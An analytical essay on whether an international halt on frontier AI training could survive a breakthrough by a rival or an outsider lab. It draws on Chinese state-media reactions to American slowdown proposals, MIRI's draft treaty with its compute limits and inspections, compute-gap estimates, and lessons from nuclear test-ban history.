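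The Chinese government blocked live video coverage of Ke's match at the last minute, which no American president could have done. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* found little alarm in Wuzhen afterwards. One coach of small children said he no longer cared about the results and was thinking about how AI could help his pupils. He was speaking at DeepMind's own event, so his calm is weak evidence of how the country felt. Still, the demand for action seems to have come from officials, scientists and companies rather than a frightened public, which is roughly what Mieczkowski argued about the United States in 1957. China had not accepted any limit on AI at the time, so the government could respond by spending more.

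### How state media told the story of R1

In January 2025 the shock came from China, and Chinese state media described DeepSeek's R1 as a national victory. Xinhua, the state news agency, used a phrase that means "arrival out of nowhere" and wrote that China now led while the United States followed, according to Liu and Widder. Another Xinhua article said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. By this account, sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate for themselves.

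The claim of a lead was exaggerated, since R1 had roughly matched an American model that was already on sale. It could also make a large American advance more of a shock, because people who have read that China is ahead, or nearly so, will be more surprised than people who assume their country is behind. The story of the failed blockade also makes a halt harder to argue for, because an agreement to limit computing power would look much like the restrictions that Chinese engineers had supposedly just defeated.

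In July 2026, three days before Moonshot released K3, People's Daily published an article with a gentler message. It rejected the Sputnik comparison because, it said, the phrase implies a shift in power and justifies confrontation between blocs. It traced DeepSeek's success to a Chinese tradition of harmony and shared benefit, and said Chinese innovation aimed to provide public goods, not to outcompete rival powers. It also cited Xi Jinping's warning that nobody should use scientific advances to contain another country's development.

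This is poor evidence of what Chinese planners want. The same article claimed breakthroughs in hypersonic systems, and the 2017 plan openly aimed for China to lead the world. Still, official language matters if leaders need to defend restraint at home. A government that has told its citizens that AI is a shared good and that racing is a Western habit can easily justify joining a mutual limit, though it can just as easily justify refusing one by calling it containment.

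### The reply to the American calls for a slowdown

Chinese commentators chose the second explanation in September 2026, when Amodei and other American executives called for pacing. Exame (2026) reports that three engineers complained on social media. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that people who already have resources can withstand a pause but those still building a career cannot. He feared that a general pause would close the frontier before newer companies could compete. Lin Junyang, formerly the lead researcher on Qwen, protested that Americans were telling others to slow down just as they tried to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the same people always got to set the rules and then change them.

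State media made the complaint political. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, accused Amodei of proposing a quiet "AI Cold War" to widen the American lead. Its article *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. China Daily, also state-run, compared the proposed coordination to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

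The experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought that Amodei and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, both wanted to contain China, though the two seemed to disagree. Johnson had just said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times chose whom to interview, so the agreement among those experts is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think.

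The charge of containment had a basis in what Amodei wrote. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. He expected his measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. He also wrote that pacing the frontier globally would require China's cooperation and would be much harder to achieve. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that the United States would invite China to cooperate only after securing its lead.

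Zhang's objection applies to some limits more than others. If both countries slow down at the same rate, the leader stays ahead, but if both accept a fixed ceiling, the follower can keep working until it catches up. A fixed ceiling should therefore appeal to China more than Amodei's proposal did, unless the agreement also denied Chinese companies the chips they would need to catch up. A ceiling would still conflict with China's aim of leading the world by 2030.

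Chinese companies did not slow down. Z.ai (Zhipu) announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion), and it set aside 60 per cent of it for its next model and for a system that could train itself. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and ByteDance had just published a roadmap towards AI that improves its own code. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, counted 16 Chinese releases in a month. None of this shows what these companies would do under a binding halt, because American companies were hurrying too and nobody had offered the Chinese ones anything in return for stopping.

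### More favourable voices

Some Chinese institutions take the danger seriously. The bodies that oversee technical standards and the internet have warned that AI may develop beyond human control. The China Daily article that mocked the American executives also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. In an article published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main arena of rivalry between great powers but also asked for strong safeguards and global governance.

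Xi himself said something similar in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he proposed to Trump that their governments strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks, according to a Xinhua report carried in Diario Correo's *Xi Jinping pide a Trump cooperar para mantener la IA bajo control* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's rejection of global rules, so in their public statements, China was more willing to cooperate than the United States.

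But keeping AI under human control is compatible with building it as fast as possible. The 2017 plan that set the target of leading the world also promised AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable", along with laws and safety supervision. Xi presented AI cooperation as a source of economic growth when he spoke to the other leaders in Shenzhen a day earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) describes its subject as safe deployment and responsible application, which concerns how people use AI, not how capable it may become.

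The Bulgarian news site Vesti offers a plausible explanation for the gap between these statements and the reaction in September. It says China's leaders treat domestic rules and foreign competition as separate matters, so they strictly control Chinese companies but are reluctant to accept outside limits on development. If so, Beijing's willingness to regulate AI is a poor guide to whether it would agree to a halt.

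### American models that few people in China can use

The strongest American models of 2026 do not seem to have caused a Chinese Sputnik moment. In September the Chinese commentators discussed the motives of American companies much more than the abilities of their models. The closest thing to a reaction to the restricted models came from an engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1. According to NDTV Profit, he rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He worried about access, whereas Schumer had worried about national position after R1.

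The Chinese reaction to Mythos may have been calm because Anthropic kept the model from the public, so Chinese users had only descriptions of what it could do. R1, by contrast, alarmed Americans after it became a free app that millions of them could try. Chinese engineers were also used to an American lead, since they had been training their models on the outputs of American ones. Officials may have been more worried than they admitted, because a government that controls the press has no reason to advertise a rival's success. A secret or restricted American leap might therefore alarm Chinese leaders without becoming a public event.

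### Could Chinese leaders absorb a shock quietly?

One view is that leaders who face no competitive elections can wait out a shock. Nobody in China can campaign on a missile gap as Kennedy did. The government can block a broadcast, as it did in 2017, and tell state media to cover something else.

Xi's conduct in November 2026 offers some support. Days after the United States tightened its chip rules, he welcomed Trump at the airport, the first such welcome in nearly five decades, and hugged him. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains the warmth as an attempt to stop a spiral of further controls. She thought Beijing should also hold off on restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need. An American president who embraced a rival days after a similar blow would have faced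 a backlash in Congress. However, the chip rules were a hostile policy, not a breakthrough, and Xi had reason to be patient because Trump could still soften them.

The opposing view is that nationalism and the goal of self-reliance make it hard for Chinese leaders to back down. Chinese media have taught the public that American limits are attempts to strangle China, so a leader who kept a limit while the United States pulled ahead would seem to be giving in. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in the same week as the hug. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

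Pressure can also come from sources other than elections. Ding warned in 2018 against thinking of Chinese AI policy as a single top-down plan, because ministries, provinces, laboratories and companies all pursue their own interests in it. These groups could privately demand an end to a halt, as McMahon, Strauss and the Joint Chiefs did over the hydrogen bomb, mostly without the public's knowledge. The Soviet Union, which had no competitive elections, resumed nuclear tests in 1961 and kept making biological weapons after promising to stop.

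The first view is more convincing about public opinion, and the second about pressure inside the state. A Chinese leader who wanted to keep a halt could probably ignore a popular outcry for longer than an American president could. But he might not want to keep it, especially if he believed the Americans had cheated. The Chinese coverage of September suggests that many officials would find that easy to believe. If he decided to break the halt, he could do so without announcing it. An American president who gave in to a shock would probably have to do so in public, with votes in Congress and speeches about winning, and China would know within days.

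## Could an international halt to frontier AI survive a rival's breakthrough?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, sets out in detail how an international halt could work. It presents a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary, as an illustration that negotiators would have to revise. The treaty would make leaving a halt slow and expensive, but would give leaders little help in the first weeks after a shock.

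### The draft agreement

The draft bars members from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would have ruled it out. Members may keep using stronger models that they trained before the halt, but may not train them much further.

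Members would also have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored group is too slow to be much use for cheating.

Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so counting chips is not enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls threefold each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training.

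The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council in which each has a veto. A technical body would track chips and test models, and both countries would also use their own intelligence services to check for cheating. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year in each country, but the council would have to approve each visit unanimously. Under this wording, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, although refusing would look suspicious.

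#### What a non-member's advance would trigger

Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition try to stop progress by non-members rather than resume its own development in response. Members would deny non-members advanced chips and could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft agreement allows, but does not oblige, members to use sabotage, seize chips or launch a military strike against a project that is trying to build superintelligence.

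The draft relies heavily on wide membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. They also accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

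A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger, wording taken from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that withdrew to catch up would therefore lose the means to do so before it was free to try. It would still face sanctions or attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

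The agreement is much easier to amend if its two leading members, the United States and China, agree. Scher and colleagues think the need for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure. It does protect them from pressure in one country, but if a shock alarmed both, the two could raise the limits without asking any other member.

#### Politics at home

None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with elections, legislatures or a change of government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets, but they expect leaders to find the political will once they understand the danger. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that a crisis, a near miss or popular demand might prompt rapid action.

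The political will behind a halt can fade. MIRI compares its proposal with wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, and concedes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The allies could see the threat from Hitler's armies, but many voters would take a strong foreign model that harmed nobody as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated.

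### A breakthrough one year into the halt

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have joined the halt. A year later, a laboratory in a country that stayed out releases an open-weight model stronger than any that members may train. The secret project behind it need not be enormous. About 1,000 hidden H100s, worth some $31 million at 2025 prices, could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at half speed, almost four times the limit.

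The outsider would find it much harder to beat the models that members trained before the halt. To match one that had taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the same chips it already has, the outsider would need methods about 25 times more efficient, or roughly three years of progress at the usual rate. Its model could therefore be stronger than anything members are allowed to train but weaker than what they already have.

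#### The first day

The laboratory publishes the weights, and its model takes first place in one popular ranking, as Kimi K3 did. Shares in AI companies fall. News outlets report that an outsider has overtaken the coalition, although its members still use better models.

The agreement gives leaders few immediate answers. Members must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain themselves within five days, but these deadlines do not bind non-members. The head of the technical body may change the training limit at once if delay would threaten security, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. Scher and colleagues presumably had a stricter limit in mind, but the wording does not require one, so politicians who see falling behind as the threat could demand a temporary increase in the limit.

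Members of Congress also ask where the chips came from. If they suspect that China supplied them, the outsider's advance leads to a dispute between the United States and China, the two governments on which the halt depends.

#### The first month

Companies that are not allowed to train new models now have an argument for doing so, and they have used it before. According to Transformer, the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War". Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Although the rival here is not China, lobbyists could easily suggest that China is behind it.

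Government testers meanwhile find that the new model is weaker overall than the best older ones. Whether this calms anyone depends on how quickly they publish. The draft's testing procedure covers only models that members train with permission, so the coalition would have to improvise a procedure for a foreign release.

Members impose sanctions, and some officials propose destroying the laboratory's data centre. A strike could stop the laboratory from building a successor, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. If the technical body raised the limit on the first day, the 30-day increase is about to expire, and the council has to decide whether to extend it.

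#### The first year

Now suppose the laboratory finds more chips and trains a successor that beats the older models too. The claim that the coalition is behind has become accurate, and an American president has four main options:

- **Withdraw lawfully**, which means a year's wait and the loss of the country's large chip clusters.
- **Break the agreement** and start training in the monitored data centres, in full view of Chinese inspectors.
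- **Agree with China to raise the limit**, perhaps to 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Keep the limit** and try harder to stop the laboratory.

If the halt fails, it seems most likely to be because the two governments raise the limit together. Neither would have broken its word or let the other get ahead, and each could tell its public that it had acted. But if they raised the limit after every foreign advance, the outsider would in effect set the pace of development.

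### Why the halt might collapse

Economic pressure would begin before any shock. During a halt, companies would be selling ageing models, and a foreign competitor could then give away a newer one. Small Chinese laboratories already have to keep releasing models to raise money. In Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial-services firm, calls stalling an "existential risk" for them. American companies that depend on outside investors would face similar pressure.

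Researchers might also leave. Scher and colleagues estimate the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. If a few dozen of those critical staff moved to a country outside the coalition, the halt would have helped create a competitor to the coalition. The draft allows officials to monitor where such people work but does not stop them from emigrating.

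Leaders would also get little credit for keeping the halt, because the public would see the foreign model but not any catastrophe the halt had prevented. Lost revenue probably would not end a halt on its own, but it would motivate well-funded campaigners to exploit that imbalance.

Distrust is harder to overcome. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips unless inspectors can physically check. The notes to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggest that after a major AI security incident Beijing would refuse to share what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. If Chinese officials did this after the outsider's release, Americans might conclude that China was hiding something.

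A halt would be hardest to enforce against the most dangerous rival. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Katzke and Futerman cite this danger as an argument against racing, but it applies equally to enforcing a halt by military means. Governments might therefore threaten a strike, fail to carry it out, and face even louder demands to resume frontier AI development.

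A dangerous open-weight model would also make the halt's original limits on training inadequate. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would then have to control the use of AI models too, which would be more invasive. Citizens would have to accept stricter rules just after the existing ones had failed.

### Why it might hold: followers depend on the leader

Much of the fear that a rival will race ahead assumes it would keep up its present speed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. The article puts their gap with the best American models at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates in it that the gap could almost double without distillation.

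Some Chinese executives seem to agree about the limits of copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he also thought that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but hardly surpass Claude. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

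#### ChinaTalk's estimates

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six to seven, if they could not follow American work. The estimate rests mainly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and on past trends this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that gap.

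Sixteenfold is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a laboratory's lead. An American laboratory that gave up half its chips would lose only about three months of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China before it slows down.

The same figures suggest a rough timetable for a halt that China did not join. Chinese companies could keep learning from the frozen American models and match them in six or seven months. To go further, they would have to develop abilities they could not copy. If their computing power kept growing as before, they would have enough for a model more advanced than the American ones about 13 or 14 months after the halt began.

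ChinaTalk's argument is stronger when applied to a joint halt that leaves a small laboratory outside. That laboratory would have fewer chips than China and nobody to follow once the leading developers had stopped. Most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, come from companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so a coalition could restrict the laboratory's supplies.

Recent events suggest that restricting chips slows companies down. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computing, which an American rule of November 2026 covers, makes up a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays reports that Zhipu's next leading model is behind schedule, and that the gap between Moonshot's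 major releases could grow from six months to more than a year without overseas chips. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the companies may gain sympathy from such complaints, but Tencent's president has also admitted that its training will slow.

#### Objections to the estimates

The gap was shrinking until recently. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

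Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

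Mozilla promotes open models, and its figures end at the start of September. By late November, after American companies had released stronger models, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could widen to nine months. The disagreement shows that a lead measured in any one season is an unreliable basis for planning a halt.

The Chinese company Moonshot also disputes how much it owes to American work. VOA reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk counters that companies with few chips have no particular reason to find better methods faster than companies with many, and that Chinese discoveries also help American laboratories. This is plausible for ordinary progress, but a single unexpected discovery could still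 make the estimate wrong. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold.

The estimate of how much distillation helps relies on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments, and other estimates vary widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) assumed that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth about 14 to 29 months. ChinaTalk suspects that the true American lead is two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies wait longer to release finished models.

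This dependence may not last, and a halt negotiated because of it could outlast it. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. Chinese companies that learn to manage without this data will lose less if American laboratories stop. The technology analyst Zhang Yi expects the new restrictions to speed up the adoption of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

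### What might help

#### Publish regular assessments

A coalition could make shocks smaller by telling the public what to expect. American and Chinese specialists could publish a joint report every three months on the strongest models outside the halt, how many chips their developers probably have and when they might pass the limit. When a strong model appeared, leaders could say whether it was ahead of the forecast. This would require changing two rules in the draft agreement. The head of the technical body may publish detailed test results only to reduce the risk of human extinction, and full reviews take place every three years.

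Specialists' assessments can be wrong or frightening. If the specialists missed a secret project, the public would trust them less just when their judgement was most needed. An accurate report of a rival's rapid progress could itself cause a Sputnik moment. Governments also hide what they know to protect their intelligence sources, as Eisenhower did with the U-2 photographs.

#### Put the limits in law

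A ratified treaty, backed by a separate law that bans training above the limit, would take longer to undo than an executive promise, which a president can drop in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues cite the law Congress passed in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, a similar law could keep the domestic ban in force until Congress repealed it.

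A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which makes a halt hard to start as well as to end. Treaties also fail when one side stops believing in them. The United States left a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty had no end date. In China, a law would do little to restrain leaders who also control the legislature and the courts.

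#### Agree on responses short of resuming

Leaders need something to announce on the first day. Members could agree in advance on a series of steps, each with a published trigger:

1. Test the foreign model jointly and publish the results within two weeks.
2. Stop chip exports and restrict the travel and assets of those responsible if the model exceeds the limit.
3. Spend more on defences against whatever the model can do, such as finding flaws in software.
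4. Decide together on further pressure if the laboratory continues.

This would let a government act without training a stronger model, much as Eisenhower bought missiles while keeping the nuclear test moratorium. The first and third steps would be useful even if sanctions failed.

Sanctions usually delay a determined government without stopping it, so critics would soon call these responses inadequate. Published triggers also give opponents a list of failures to point to. A step that seems reasonable in a treaty, such as destroying a data centre, may be too dangerous to take against a powerful country.

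#### Win support from both parties

The government could give the opposition a stake in a halt by including members of both parties in the negotiations, giving them the same classified intelligence, and asking them to present the assessments together. Before a shock, most voters prefer caution, so neither party would have to start by taking an unpopular position.

However, bipartisan support cannot bind candidates in the next election, and leaders of both parties can raise the alarm together, as they did after R1. A party may also demand concessions in return for its support, such as looser limits or more military spending.

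#### Keep the ability to resume

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 test ban treaty on conditions. They told the Senate that the country should have four safeguards:

- a vigorous programme of the underground tests that the treaty still allowed;
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it;
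- better means of detecting violations.

Kennedy accepted the Joint Chiefs' safeguards in writing before the Senate voted on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The safeguards gave military leaders and doubtful senators a reason to support the treaty, and the United States never resumed atmospheric tests. In return, the treaty's supporters accepted continued weapons development underground.

Three of the safeguards have fairly natural equivalents for AI. Companies could still use existing models and build specialised systems for medicine or transport. Governments could employ frontier researchers on safety, much as an international centre set up in 1994 gave peaceful work to former Soviet weapons scientists. Verification would take the place of test detection.

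Readiness to resume is a harder problem. The draft leaves chips intact in monitored buildings, so members would in practice stay ready to resume until they gave notice to withdraw. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might therefore break out before others could respond. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

A few months' preparation for a nuclear test also threatened the Soviet Union less than an AI training project that was ready to start would threaten China. The more convincingly an American president told Congress that the country could restart training quickly, the more reason Beijing would have to prepare to do the same. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips. These would reduce the danger of a breakout, but they would remove the readiness to restart that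 sceptics at home wanted.

### With the main rivals inside or outside

These remedies depend on who has joined:

| Remedy | United States and China both inside | China outside |
|---|---|---|
| Published assessments | Help to separate a minor advance from a real lead | May only confirm that China is about to pass the limit |
| Law | Slows a hasty withdrawal | Gains time, but keeps the country still while a strong rival moves |
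| Agreed responses | Strongest, since members control most of the chip supply | Limited to chip controls and defence |
| Support from both parties | Helps leaders to withstand an exaggerated alarm | Would have to survive an accurate one |
| Readiness to resume | Reassures sceptics but makes each member fear the other | Essential to keep public support |

With both governments inside the agreement, its design should mainly aim to stop an outsider's model from setting them against each other. Joint assessments and agreed responses help most, along with changing the inspection rule so that neither country can veto a visit to its own sites. Katzke and Futerman give some reason for optimism. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and verification has worked in the past when such a distinction was easy to make. Their view is less convincing while companies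 use similar chips and methods for both.

If China did not join, a long halt would probably not survive, however well its supporters had prepared the public. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development, has called the possibility that China would not do the same the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of a television interview, *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem, which makes China hard to recruit to a halt while Washington describes restraint as a way to stay ahead.

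A halt without China would therefore need a time limit shorter than the American lead, a published review date and chips ready for use. On ChinaTalk's figures, six months would be fairly cautious and a year would be risky. Such a pause could give laboratories time to test safeguards or governments time to negotiate. If it ended on schedule, a Chinese release the following month would come too late to cut it short.
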